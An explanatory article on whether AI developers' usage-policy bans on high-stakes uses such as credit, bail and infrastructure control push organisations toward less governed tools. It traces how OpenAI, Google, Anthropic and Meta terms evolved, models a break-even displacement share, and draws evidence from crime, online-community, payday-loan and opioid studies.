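# Do sector-wide bans in AI usage terms push high-stakes users toward less governed tools?

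## What do AI usage terms forbid in infrastructure, credit and justice?

AI usage terms are a developer's rules for what customers may do with its AI model. Most developers publish them as a "usage policy" or "acceptable use policy", and a contract or licence makes them binding. Many of the rules cover things that almost nobody defends, such as malware or sexual images of children. Others cover ordinary, lawful work in which a bad output can do serious damage, such as deciding who gets a loan, advising a judge on whether to keep a defendant in jail, or running the pumps at a waterworks. Organisations that do this work are high-stakes users, meaning their use of AI can affect people's safety, liberty, money or access to essential services.

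Developers write these rules without involving users or outside partners. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) argues that developers decide what counts as unacceptable largely based on their own legal, political and reputational risks, rather than the risks to users.

Strict terms are appealing because banning a model from a task such as sentencing keeps its errors out of those decisions. Critics answer that the forbidden use often moves to another tool, which is called displacement. They worry that the other tool will be less governed, meaning that its vendor, regulator and user together will apply fewer effective checks. An organisation can make the move openly by signing with a different supplier. Use can also be covert, when people use a tool against its terms or their employer's rules and tell nobody.

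No published study appears to measure whether usage terms push users toward less governed tools, so the argument that they do relies on evidence from similar cases. It also tends to assume that the large developers still forbid whole fields of work. That was broadly true of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2023, but it describes most of the terms in force at the end of 2026 poorly.

### How the terms bind, and who can stop a use

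Customers rarely sign a usage policy separately. Instead, the service contract incorporates it, as OpenAI's *Education terms* do "by reference", so a breach of the policy is also a breach of the contract. Developers who let people download a model usually write the rules into its copyright licence. Klyman contrasts both arrangements with the model card, a technical description that may list unsuitable uses but is not binding. Corporate customers can negotiate looser terms than the published ones, and because those contracts are private, outsiders can't be sure what a given bank or ministry has agreed to.

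What a developer can do about a breach depends mostly on where the model runs.

A closed model is one that customers reach only through its developer or an authorised host, such as a cloud company, so every request passes through machines that one of them controls. The vendor can therefore see a forbidden use and stop it, at least in principle. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, describes a team that runs detection and monitoring, and lists penalties of a warning, throttled or limited access, suspension and termination. Google uses both automated systems and human review to find misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page.

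It is less clear how often vendors enforce their terms. Of fourteen developers whose transparency reports Klyman cites, ten disclosed some detail about enforcement and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. A cloud host that carries models from many developers would need a different set of filters for each developer's policy, and Klyman found little evidence that hosts had built them. These findings date from 2024. A vendor can see that a prompt asks for a credit assessment, but it still cannot see whether a loan officer then weighed the answer or accepted it without review, because that happens in the lender's own software.

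An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The developer can attach the same prohibitions but has almost no way to notice when someone ignores them. The legal basis for enforcing them is also weaker. Klyman reports doubts about whether copyright protects model weights, and an argument that developers cannot sue users who received the model from someone else. Some open-weight models, including Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and xAI's Grok-1, were released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict what they are used for.

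Klyman still expects private companies to comply with such licences, because their lawyers dislike the risk of non-compliance, but expects the licences to have much less effect on individuals.

An in-house system is one that an organisation builds or runs itself, often on an open-weight model. Only the organisation's managers and whichever regulator has authority over them can see a use and halt it. The developer of a licensed model still has usage terms that apply, but it cannot see or halt a use that breaks them. If a bank trained the model itself, no outside developer's usage terms apply.

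### Bans, conditions and approvals

Terms on high-stakes work come in three forms. A sector-wide ban forbids a whole field of use, whatever precautions the user takes. A conditional permission allows a use if specified safeguards are in place, typically review by a qualified person. An approval requirement forbids a use until the developer reviews and approves the particular customer.

A fair amount of confusion comes from wording that falls between a ban and a condition. Suppose the terms forbid "automated decisions" about credit. A lender whose software refuses applicants with no human involved has clearly broken the rule, but a lender whose staff read the model's assessment and then decide for themselves arguably has not. A cautious compliance officer may well read the rule as a ban on credit work, though its literal effect is close to requiring that a human decide. Much of the change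 in these policies since 2023 has been developers stating that requirement explicitly.

### OpenAI from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI at first reviewed the applications that developers built on its models, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), which goes back to February 2021. In October 2022 it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval, and in November it stopped asking them to register applications and turned to monitoring. In February 2023 it merged its rules into a single policy, with more specific guidance on what it disallowed in industries it considered high-risk. The changelog doesn't explain this sequence. A plausible reading is that once OpenAI no longer reviewed each application in advance, a list of forbidden fields was an easy way to keep out the riskiest applications.

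OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) prohibited, among other uses, activity with a high risk of economic harm, activity with a high risk of physical harm, and high-risk government decision-making, and listed specific uses under each. The economic-harm list covered automated determinations of eligibility for credit, employment, education and public assistance; *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored language models in cybercrime, reprints the wording. The government list covered law enforcement, criminal justice, migration and asylum. The physical-harm list covered the management or operation of critical infrastructure in energy, transport and water, as well as weapons development and "military and warfare", which *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) quotes.

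The entries on criminal justice and infrastructure were sector-wide bans with no exceptions, while the credit entry banned only automated decisions about eligibility. The list looks deliberate because the same 2023 policy used human review as a safeguard elsewhere. OpenAI forbade tailored financial advice only when no qualified person had reviewed the information, but it did not extend that condition to lending, policing or power stations.

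OpenAI rewrote the policy in January 2024. Press reports at the time, which Klyman cites, noted that it no longer included the line on "military and warfare" and linked the removal to partnerships with armed forces. A less noticed change moved policing and infrastructure into the looser category that credit already occupied. The later wording, which *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reprints, forbade "making automated decisions in domains that affect an individual's rights or well-being". Its examples included law enforcement, migration, the management of critical infrastructure, essential services, credit and insurance. The policy did not specify what applied when a person took part in the decision.

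OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, barred the automation of high-stakes decisions "in sensitive areas without human review". The thirteen areas listed included critical infrastructure, "financial activities and credit" and law enforcement. In these three fields, such automation was now allowed on the condition of human review. National security was also on the list, but it required OpenAI's review and approval as well.

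The current version took effect on 20 November 2026, with three changes that matter for high-stakes users. The human-review rule now covers high-stakes "actions" as well as decisions, including transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. That wording suits software agents, which can act as well as recommend. Law enforcement use now requires approval, as national security and intelligence use already did. OpenAI also now states that it may grant case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions, each valid only for the approved partner, use and conditions.

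OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) presents most of the 2026 changes as clarification and as the incorporation of national security principles the company already had. Express permissions in existing agreements remain in force. A police department without such an agreement needed a human reviewer under the 2025 text, and under the 2026 text it also needs OpenAI's consent. The rules for police use have therefore moved from a ban, to a ban on automation, to required human review, to human review plus OpenAI's approval. The last step tightened the rules after earlier ones had loosened them.

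The criteria for approval are in a separate document, OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships. In it, the company commits to refusing mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade legal oversight. The principles rule out automated determinations that a person meets the legal standard for arrest or detention, but they don't categorically rule out investigations, intelligence work or even targeting. OpenAI plans to build up precedents case by case, an approach it compares to common law. It shares those precedents internally, so a sheriff's office that wants to know in advance whether a use is allowed can consult the general principles but not the decisions.

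### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google made a similar change more quietly. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) banned automated decisions in domains that affect rights or well-being, such as finance, law, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare, and mentioned no exception for human supervision. The clause appeared in a list of content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", which left its reach uncertain. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) narrowed the rule to decisions that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" and are made without human supervision. It also lets Google make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

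Google's update may have changed only the wording of its rule. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that the update introduced no new policies and did not alter enforcement. Best of AI's *Google says customers can use its AI in 'high-risk' domains* (2024), a digest of a TechCrunch story, likewise reports that human supervision had always been enough to permit such use. If so, a bank's lawyer who read the 2023 text and advised the bank against using Google's models was following a ban that Google did not think it had imposed. Because customers act on what they read, loose drafting may have caused some of any displacement to less governed tools in 2023 and 2024.

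According to the same digest, in December 2024 OpenAI prohibited automated high-risk decisions altogether, while Anthropic allowed them under the supervision of a qualified professional. Anthropic thus allowed conditional use before OpenAI did. It also had by far the longest list of prohibitions, so a longer policy is not necessarily a stricter one.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison for 2025, using the terms of five developers collected that November. Anthropic required a human in the loop and disclosure to the people affected in areas such as law, healthcare, insurance, employment and housing. Anthropic and OpenAI both had extensive prohibitions on criminal justice and surveillance uses, while Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had no such category. All but DeepSeek set requirements for high-stakes situations.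 A lender or an agency that found one vendor's rules burdensome could therefore have found lighter ones among the closed models, without using an open-weight system.

Anthropic's current policy keeps that structure but is much more detailed. It defines eleven areas of "high-risk AI recommendations", including credit, and adds rules for machinery that do not appear in Davidson and colleagues' account of the 2025 terms. Before anyone relies or acts on a high-risk recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to judge the output in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one. The person affected must also be told that AI produced the recommendation.

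Anthropic also writes that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", but later forbids customers to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes". The two statements are compatible because the prohibition applies to uses, not customers. A police force may have Claude summarise case law or draft a recruitment notice, but may not use it to decide whom to investigate, charge, detain or release, which is the central work of a criminal justice system. For those decisions, the rule is as absolute as anything OpenAI wrote in 2023, and stricter in one respect, because it also covers suggestions.

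Anthropic allows one exception to its restrictions. It may sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal authority, if it judges the safeguards adequate. In practice, this makes some otherwise forbidden government uses approval-only, although Anthropic does not use that term. Its dispute with the Pentagon over military limits arose from contracts with one such customer.

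Meta is the exception to the general trend. Its *Use Policy* for Llama 3, an open-weight model, forbids activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including uses related to the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Llama 2 had the same line, as does the Llama 4 text preserved in the licence database ScanCode LicenseDB. Klyman objected to the line in 2024, arguing that Meta had defined neither critical infrastructure nor heavy machinery, so a robotics company that used Llama to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly be in breach.

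The clause can also be read more narrowly, as applying only where the activity actually endangers people. The grammar does not settle which reading is right. Enough users have had trouble with the licence that Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* opens with what to do if you are not sure whether it permits your use. The same page lists Muse, a newer family of models, next to Llama.

### What thirty policies looked like in 2024

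The fullest survey of usage terms is Klyman's, which covers the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Twelve of the developers had open-weight flagship models and eighteen had closed ones. Klyman coded every line of the policies for the uses it prohibited and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and Meta's 44. The policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi contained 6.

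Counterintuitively, open-weight developers that had a policy prohibited more uses on average than closed developers did (24.5 versus 20). Klyman offers several explanations, including that many open developers copy a standard licence with a long list of prohibitions, and that the average excludes those with no policy. The most interesting explanation is that developers give up little by prohibiting a use when nobody can enforce the prohibition. With standard deviations of about 14 and 15, the gap is too small to be strong evidence by itself, but it is a reason not to treat the length of a list as a measure of control.

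Klyman found that many policies effectively exclude some firms without naming them. Seven developers prohibited weapons-related content, which would stop an arms manufacturer from using the model for its main business unless it negotiated a private contract. Five restricted certain kinds of surveillance, which similarly affects spyware companies and some defence contractors. Eight restricted medical advice, and five (Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also restricted legal and financial advice, which affects any organisation that sells services in those fields. Klyman adds that a policy may allow an industry to use a model but prohibit that industry's most common applications.

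The paper also contains an early version of the displacement argument. Klyman suggests that some developers who want commercial customers may publish models with no usage policy because a client's risk-averse legal team could recommend an unrestricted model over a restricted one. This is a conjecture about developers' motives, with no data on what legal teams do. If it is right, the pressure to choose a less restricted model would come from the client's legal department, not from reckless engineers.

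The census counted a use as prohibited whenever a policy explicitly referred to it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all changed their policies since, so the census is out of date as a guide to what is forbidden now.

### The bans that became conditions, and those that remain

Many of the bans assumed in the displacement argument no longer exist. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic permit AI in credit decisions if a person reviews or supervises them. OpenAI and Anthropic also permit its use in running infrastructure, with safeguards.

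| Terms | Running critical infrastructure | Credit decisions | Policing and criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Banned | Automated eligibility decisions banned | Banned |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Human review | Human review | Human review |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Human review | Human review | OpenAI's approval and human review for law enforcement |
| Google, December 2024 | Not named | Human supervision | Not named |
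| Anthropic, current | Human able to stop the equipment, independent safety limits | Review by a qualified person, disclosure | Making or suggesting decisions banned |

Commercial practice follows the same pattern. In September 2026 OpenAI began subsidising access to its models for water systems, electricity providers and local governments, to help them defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Defending a utility's network differs from operating its valves, but OpenAI clearly wants water companies as customers. Legislators have moved in a similar direction in at least one field. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson cites an Illinois law that restricts AI therapy to services delivered by licensed professionals, and sees a consensus between such laws and the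 revised terms of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The remaining flat bans are narrower, and most concern the state's power over individuals. Anthropic bans making or suggesting criminal justice decisions, predictive policing, facial recognition and tracking people without their consent. OpenAI bans predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", real-time biometric identification in public spaces, and facial recognition databases without the subjects' consent. Both ban weapons development. Meta bans using Llama for military purposes or to operate critical infrastructure. If flat bans are displacing users in late 2026, the effect is probably strongest among police forces, courts and arms makers, and much weaker among lenders.

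### A loan refusal

Take a lender that has a model read an application, judge the applicant's creditworthiness and recommend a refusal.

Anthropic's credit category explicitly covers approving or denying a loan, setting its amount or rate, and producing a creditworthiness assessment for such a decision. A lender may use Claude to refuse a loan if a qualified person reviews the recommendation before the refusal takes effect and the applicant is clearly told that AI played a part, though the lender need not name Claude. Loan approvals also need human review. Anthropic waives it for some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for loans.

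Anthropic does not apply its high-risk requirements to internal summaries that are not themselves the recommendation, or to software that applies a fixed formula in which the model exercises no judgment about the person. For example, they would probably not apply if a lender had Claude extract income figures from payslips and feed them into a conventional scorecard.

Under OpenAI's terms, refusing credit is a high-stakes action in "financial activities and credit", and the lender may not automate it without human review. OpenAI does not define who counts as a reviewer or require the lender to tell the applicant. It also forbids outright the evaluation of individuals based on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", including profiling. Read broadly, that ban could cover credit scoring itself, but this reading is hard to reconcile with a policy that lists credit among the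 things a human may review. A lender that uses only income and repayment history is therefore probably safe, while one that scores applicants on their social media posts is not.

### A bail recommendation

Now take a court office that feeds a defendant's file into a model and asks whether the judge should release the defendant before trial.

Anthropic's customers may not use Claude to make or suggest certain criminal justice decisions, including those on detention and conditional release, even if a human judge makes the final decision. Anthropic repeats the prohibition in its high-risk section to make clear that human review does not make a bail recommendation acceptable. A court may still use Claude for legal research and analysis, provided that the work does not serve a forbidden purpose. For example, Claude may summarize precedents on bail, but it may not summarize a defendant's file and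 conclude with a view on release. Some summaries will fall between these two cases and be hard to classify.

The line looks even sharper compared with the uses Anthropic allows under certain conditions, which include recommending the outcome of a civil or administrative case and determining someone's immigration or asylum status. An immigration or asylum decision can have consequences at least as grave as a few weeks in jail before trial.

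OpenAI's terms require its approval for "law enforcement" purposes, but it is not obvious that a court counts. The 2023 policy named law enforcement and criminal justice together, while the current one omits the phrase "criminal justice". If the court office falls under law enforcement, it needs OpenAI's approval. If not, a human still has to review the recommendation, because the policy also lists "legal" as a sensitive area.

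The terms also flatly ban predicting crime "solely" from traits or profiling. Bail decisions often depend on whether the defendant is likely to offend again, so a tool that scored people on age, address and family background would be forbidden no matter who reviewed its output. A tool that weighed the current charge and past failures to appear in court might be allowed because of the word "solely". Either way, the judge has to make the decision, since OpenAI prohibits automated determinations that a person meets the legal standard for detention.

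### A controller at a water plant

Finally, a utility might want a model to adjust the chlorine dose at a treatment plant minute by minute, based on sensor readings.

The section "Do Not Compromise Critical Infrastructure" in Anthropic's usage terms forbids attack and disruption: destroying or disrupting systems such as power grids and water treatment facilities, gaining unauthorised access to critical systems, and interfering with military bases. A utility that runs its own plant does none of this, though someone who read only the heading might think the section applied to it. The rules on "high-risk physical actions" are the relevant ones. They cover industrial processes where a fault could injure workers or the public, and the release or mixing of hazardous chemicals.

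These rules require a qualified individual who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time, but nobody has to approve each adjustment. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if that person steps in or if the connection to Anthropic's service drops. A controller independent of the model must enforce the limits on dose and pressure, so that no output from the model can push the plant outside them. Much of this is ordinary engineering practice for automated plants. The requirements do not apply if the utility only wants the model to monitor the sensors and report, or to propose settings that an operator checks before applying them.

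OpenAI's policy is stricter here, or at least less clear. It names critical infrastructure and forbids automating high-stakes actions "without human review". Chlorine dosing is high-stakes because it affects the safety of everyone who drinks the water. If "review" means that a person must check each action, the policy rules out a controller that acts every minute. If it means that a person must watch and be able to intervene, the arrangement that meets Anthropic's rules might also meet OpenAI's. OpenAI does not say which it means, so a cautious utility would ask before building anything.

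The same utility could download Llama 4 and run the controller on its own servers. Meta's licence has the strictest prohibition of the three, because it bans the operation of critical infrastructure and describes no safeguard that would make it acceptable. But Meta could not monitor the plant or cut off the utility's access to the model, and quite possibly would not know that the controller existed.

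## When does displacement cancel the benefit of a ban?

Suppose ten water utilities want to run their chlorine controllers on a vendor's AI model, but the vendor bans that use. If one utility runs a downloaded model instead and the other nine drop the idea, tap water has probably become safer. If nine run a downloaded model, the ban may have made things worse. The more dangerous the downloaded model is compared with the vendor's, the fewer utilities have to adopt it to cancel the ban's benefit.

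### The break-even share

Suppose a ban covers a certain number of uses. A share *d* of them moves to another tool, and the rest stop. Each use does an average harm of *h* on the vendor's tool and *H* on the substitute. Before the ban, the harm per covered use is *h*. Afterwards it is *d* × *H*, because only the displaced uses still do any harm. The ban therefore lowers total harm only if

*d* < *h* / *H*

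The ratio on the right is the break-even displacement share, the share of forbidden use that must move to a riskier tool for the ban to stop reducing total harm.

In an example with invented numbers, lenders put 1,000 loan decisions through a vendor's model that wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, or 20 people. The vendor then bans credit decisions, and the only substitute wrongly refuses 5%. If lenders move 400 of the decisions to the substitute, it also wrongly refuses 20 people, so the break-even share is 40%. If they move 200, there are 10 fewer wrongful refusals than before the ban, and if they move 600, there are 10 more.

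In this simple version, displacement alone cannot make a ban harmful. If the substitute is exactly as safe as the vendor's model, the break-even share is 100%, and a ban that every lender evades does no good but also no harm. Critics therefore have to show both that people turn to substitutes and that the substitutes are worse. Someone who thinks open-weight models are about as safe as closed ones can't also argue that bans backfire by pushing people towards them. But defenders of bans can't assume that a small amount of displacement is harmless. If the substitute wrongly refused 20% of applicants, a ban would lose its whole benefit once a tenth of the decisions moved to it.

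*H* also has to reflect the uses that move to another tool. If careful lenders obey the ban and careless ones switch, that tool's average error rate will understate the harm the careless lenders do with it.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Some people will keep using the banned tool covertly, as when a loan officer pastes applications into a personal account. The simple version leaves this out because it assumes that every forbidden use either moves to a substitute or stops. If 20% of the decisions continue covertly and the error rate stays at 2%, covert use produces 4 wrongful refusals. The substitute can then produce 16 before the ban stops helping, so the break-even share falls to 32%. Covert use is probably worse than open use, because no colleague checks the output and nobody keeps a record. If its error rate is 3%, the break-even share is 28%.

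A bigger problem is that a lender that gives up AI still has 1,000 applications to decide, and its staff make mistakes too. If they wrongly refuse 1% of applicants, the break-even share drops from 40% to 25%. If they wrongly refuse 2%, the same as the vendor's model, the break-even share is zero, so the ban has no benefit even if no lender switches to another tool, and any switching makes matters worse. If they wrongly refuse 3%, the ban does harm even without switching. The same reasoning applies to other benefits of AI, such as a faster answer or a cheaper loan, once someone has found a way to weigh them against errors.

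Economists have debated this question about payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study in whose model bans reduce borrowers' welfare, even when welfare is judged only by what borrowers want for themselves in the long run. In an experiment by the same researchers, many borrowers were willing to pay to restrict their own future choices modestly. Some restriction can therefore be worthwhile even where an outright ban is not.

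So far *d* has counted uses. Users are easier to count, but the two measures can differ a lot. Suppose the substitute is slower or less accurate, so lenders who switch use it for only half as many decisions as before. If all lenders are the same size, 80% of them would have to move before the ban stopped helping. Fewer would have to move if they used the substitute more than the model it replaced, which might happen with an open-weight model on a lender's own servers because it has no fee per request. And if the biggest lenders are the ones that move, most decisions may move even though only a small share of lenders do.

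Finally, a ban can enlarge the substitute's market. New customers bring money, experience and publicity, which may attract people the ban never affected. If every two displaced decisions lead to one more decision made with the substitute by a lender that would not otherwise have used AI, the break-even share falls to about 27%.

A ban can also have the opposite effect and reduce uses it doesn't cover. Criminologists call a fall in crimes that a preventive measure did not target "diffusion of benefits". Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute it partly to offenders' uncertainty about how far the added risk extends. An AI ban could spread in a similar way if a bank's lawyers read a rule about credit decisions and then forbid any use of the model in the loans department. Preventing more crime is purely beneficial, but a wider AI ban may stop harmless work, such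 as copying income figures from payslips, and that loss counts against the ban.

The table gives the formula for each case. Every row changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Break-even share | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Every use moves or stops, and stopping does no harm | *h* / *H* | 40% |
| A share *k* continues covertly, with harm *g* per use | (*h* − *kg*) / *H* | 28%, if *k* is 20% and *g* is 3% |
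| Each stopped use does harm *c* | (*h* − *c*) / (*H* − *c*) | 25%, if *c* is 1% |
| Users who move make *u* times as much use of the substitute | *h* / (*uH*) | 80% of users, if *u* is 0.5 |
| Each displaced use brings *m* new ones | *h* / ((1 + *m*)*H*) | 27%, if *m* is 0.5 |

Together, covert use and the harm of stopping lower the break-even share to only 15% on the table's figures. Most of the realistic complications lower the threshold, so defenders of bans should be wary of the simple formula. It is the version most favourable to bans, except where the substitute gets less use.

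### What the developer leaves out

A developer that counts only the harm done with its own model will get a different answer. In the example, its count falls from 20 wrongful refusals to none wherever the decisions go, even though society's total rises by 10 if 60% of the decisions move to the substitute. The developer has in effect set *H* to zero, so no amount of displacement could make the ban look like a mistake.

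A developer has reasons to count only the harm that involves its own model. This fits Klyman's point that developers put their own risks first, since an applicant who sues over a refused loan will name the model the lender used. A developer that wanted to count more broadly would also struggle to do so, because it can't see what former customers do next.

The same gap exists for benefits. When a lender stops using the model, the developer loses a fee, but the applicants lose whatever the model was worth to them, which could be much more. Losing the fee still gives the developer some incentive to avoid excessive bans. That may be one reason the large developers have replaced their bans on credit decisions with conditions, though the companies haven't said so.

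A moral argument supports the narrower count. Most people think that someone who refuses to take part in a harmful act is less responsible for what others then do than for harm they do themselves. A developer that accepted every use because a worse tool exists could justify nearly anything. But this argument shows only that a developer may be entitled to refuse. Whether refusing lowers total harm still depends on *d* and *H*.

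### Crime and online communities

The available estimates of *d* come from fields outside AI, where researchers studied what people did after one option was blocked. Some of these cases are much closer analogies to AI bans than others.

Criminologists have studied this question for decades in situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder in a particular setting, for example by redesigning a tram stop where robberies are common. Critics have long objected that offenders simply go elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 checks for side effects. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the project's target, in 27%. For 13 of the projects, they could also compare the crime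 displaced to nearby places with the crime prevented, and the displacement tended to be smaller.

The 26% is the proportion of checks that found any sign of displacement. It doesn't measure how much of the crime moved, so it isn't an estimate of *d* and can't be compared with the 40% in the loan example. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers coded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the percentages are only a general guide. The result from the 13 projects is closer to an estimate of *d*, but it covers only movement from place to place.

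Some displacement may also have gone undetected. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, acknowledges that offenders may move to areas that supply no data or switch to offences that victims seldom report. A lender that moved its credit decisions onto its own servers would be just as hard to detect.

Strong motivation, familiarity with the alternatives and a nearby opportunity each make displacement more likely, according to the guide. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has installed better security. When police cracked down on a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had gone elsewhere. Many had never been strongly committed to the trade and gave it up. People who steal to pay for drugs, or who make a living from crime, are more likely to find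 another target.

On all three counts, a high-stakes organisation looks more like the committed offender than the casual one. A bank has to make credit decisions every day, its engineers probably know several models, and it can open an account with another vendor in an afternoon. The crime research is a better guide to incidental uses. A court clerk who asks a chatbot about a bail file on impulse may well give up if the chatbot refuses. Of the types of displacement in the review, tactical displacement, in which offenders commit the same crime by another method, is probably the closest to switching AI tools. Guerette and Bowers found it in 22% of the checks for it, but there were only 49 such checks.

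Research on banned online communities comes closer to measuring volume. In November 2017 Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Both communities moved to their own websites. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) collected over 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each measure. They fitted trend lines before and after each date and measured the gap between them. Relative to the earlier daily average, posts dropped by 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. Both communities also attracted fewer newcomers.

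The raw totals in the same paper look much less encouraging. r/The_Donald had about 2.95 million posts in the earlier period and its successor had 2.67 million in the later one, a fall of only 10%. For r/Incels, the total rose from about 358,000 to 411,000. These totals are compatible with the trend lines, which compare activity on the new site with the level the old forum was heading towards, and r/Incels had been growing fast. Posting by Trump's supporters also climbed steeply around the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. Even so, the 73% does not mean that three-quarters of the activity vanished.

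The number of people who posted fell far more, by about half for r/The_Donald and by seven-eighths for r/Incels. Those who moved had mostly been heavy posters already, and the ban did not make them more active. The researchers matched 8,651 r/The_Donald users and 286 r/Incels users by username, and on average these people posted less after the move than before it. Counting lost customers could similarly understate the displacement of AI uses if a few large lenders made most of the decisions that moved elsewhere.

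The study also has a rough measure of *H*. In the Trump community, among posts that mentioned the group's favourite targets, the share that a classifier rated as toxic rose by 42% of its earlier average. In the incel community it didn't change significantly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it is unclear whether half as many posts would be an improvement if each user became 10% more toxic. By the formula it would be, since 0.5 × 1.1 leaves 55% of the original harm, but this assumes that harm is proportional to the number of toxic posts. A small, angry group that plans harassment out of sight might do more damage than a large one that argues in public.

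Displacement was partial largely because Reddit had supplied an audience. People came across these forums while reading others, whereas the new websites had to attract visitors on their own. This limit mostly doesn't apply to AI tools, because a credit model works just as well for a lender that is its only user. The loss of Reddit's moderators is a better parallel, since a customer who leaves a closed model also leaves its vendor's monitoring. The researchers advise platforms that are going to ban a community to do it early, while few people can follow it elsewhere. An early ban might work better for a developer for a similar reason, because lenders would not yet have built procedures around the model that they could move to another one.

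### Payday loans and opioids

Payday lending is probably the closest of these analogies, because people still have a lawful need after the ban and substitutes are already available. *Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans* (Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff, 2016) uses a national survey of over 45,000 households in each of two rounds, in January 2009 and June 2011. Arizona, Montana and New Hampshire effectively banned payday loans between the two rounds. The paper uses difference-in-differences to compare how borrowing changed in these states with how it changed in states whose laws stayed the same.

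The bans cut the share of households that used payday loans by 2.8 percentage points, or 88%. But the share that used pawnshops rose by 1.6 points, or 60%, and the share with any of three kinds of high-cost loan did not detectably change. Dividing 1.6 by 2.8 suggests that about 57% of the lost borrowers switched to pawnshops. This figure is crude, because the households that started using pawnshops weren't necessarily the ones that had lost their payday loans, but it is the closest any of these studies comes to a direct estimate of *d*. Some borrowers seem to have overdrawn their bank accounts instead. Banks closed more accounts against their customers' wishes, which usually happens after repeated overdrafts, though that result was only weakly significant and had faded by the 2013 survey.

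After the ban, borrowers moved to the products most similar to payday loans. Credit records showed no increase in the use of credit cards or ordinary consumer loans, even though some borrowers could probably have got cheaper credit. In the survey, only 16% of payday borrowers said they didn't qualify for a loan at a bank, while over half said they had chosen a payday loan over a bank loan because it was easier, faster or more convenient. If organisations behave the same way, a lender barred from one AI model will look for the replacement that requires the fewest changes to its software, and will give less weight to how well that replacement is governed.

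Whether the bans hurt borrowers depends on *h*/*H*, which is surprisingly unclear here. A typical payday loan was about $375 and cost $15 per $100 for two weeks, while a typical pawn loan was about $100 and cost $20 per $100 for a month. Judged by price alone, pawn loans were less harmful, so a ban could have helped even if every borrower had switched to them. But a pawnshop customer who can't repay loses the pawned item, and overdrafts are often more expensive than payday loans. Morgan, Strain and Seblani found that returned cheques and banks' income from overdraft fees rose after payday bans, and they note that bouncing a cheque may cost more than the loan would have. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that a regulator has to know whether payday loans are better or worse than the alternatives before restricting them.

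Without Arizona, their estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The survey also recorded only whether a household borrowed, so it could not detect changes in how often or how much each one borrowed. Among households with incomes below $50,000, high-cost borrowing fell modestly, which suggests that some people with the fewest options stopped borrowing this way.

Switching to a substitute should be easier for AI users than for payday borrowers in one respect. A state ban applies to every payday lender in the state, while usage terms bind only one developer's customers, who can find a near-identical product from another. But switching should be harder for AI users in organizations with compliance departments, which can object to a less governed tool. Households that turn to pawnshops don't face that check.

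The reformulation of OxyContin shows that a little displacement can cancel a benefit when the substitute is far more dangerous. OxyContin is a slow-release opioid painkiller, and people who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush. This change was more like a usage term than an outright ban, because the company kept selling the drug for its approved purpose and blocked one use.

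Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, tested each month from 2009 to 2011 to find where a break in the trends in opioid use and heroin deaths fitted best. Prescriptions of oxycodone, the active ingredient, stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. Within four years the heroin death rate had quadrupled. The reformulation was meant to save lives, but deaths from heroin and other opioids combined showed no detectable change in trend. This is consistent with one additional heroin death for each death from other opioids that was prevented, though it doesn't prove that the two cancelled out exactly.

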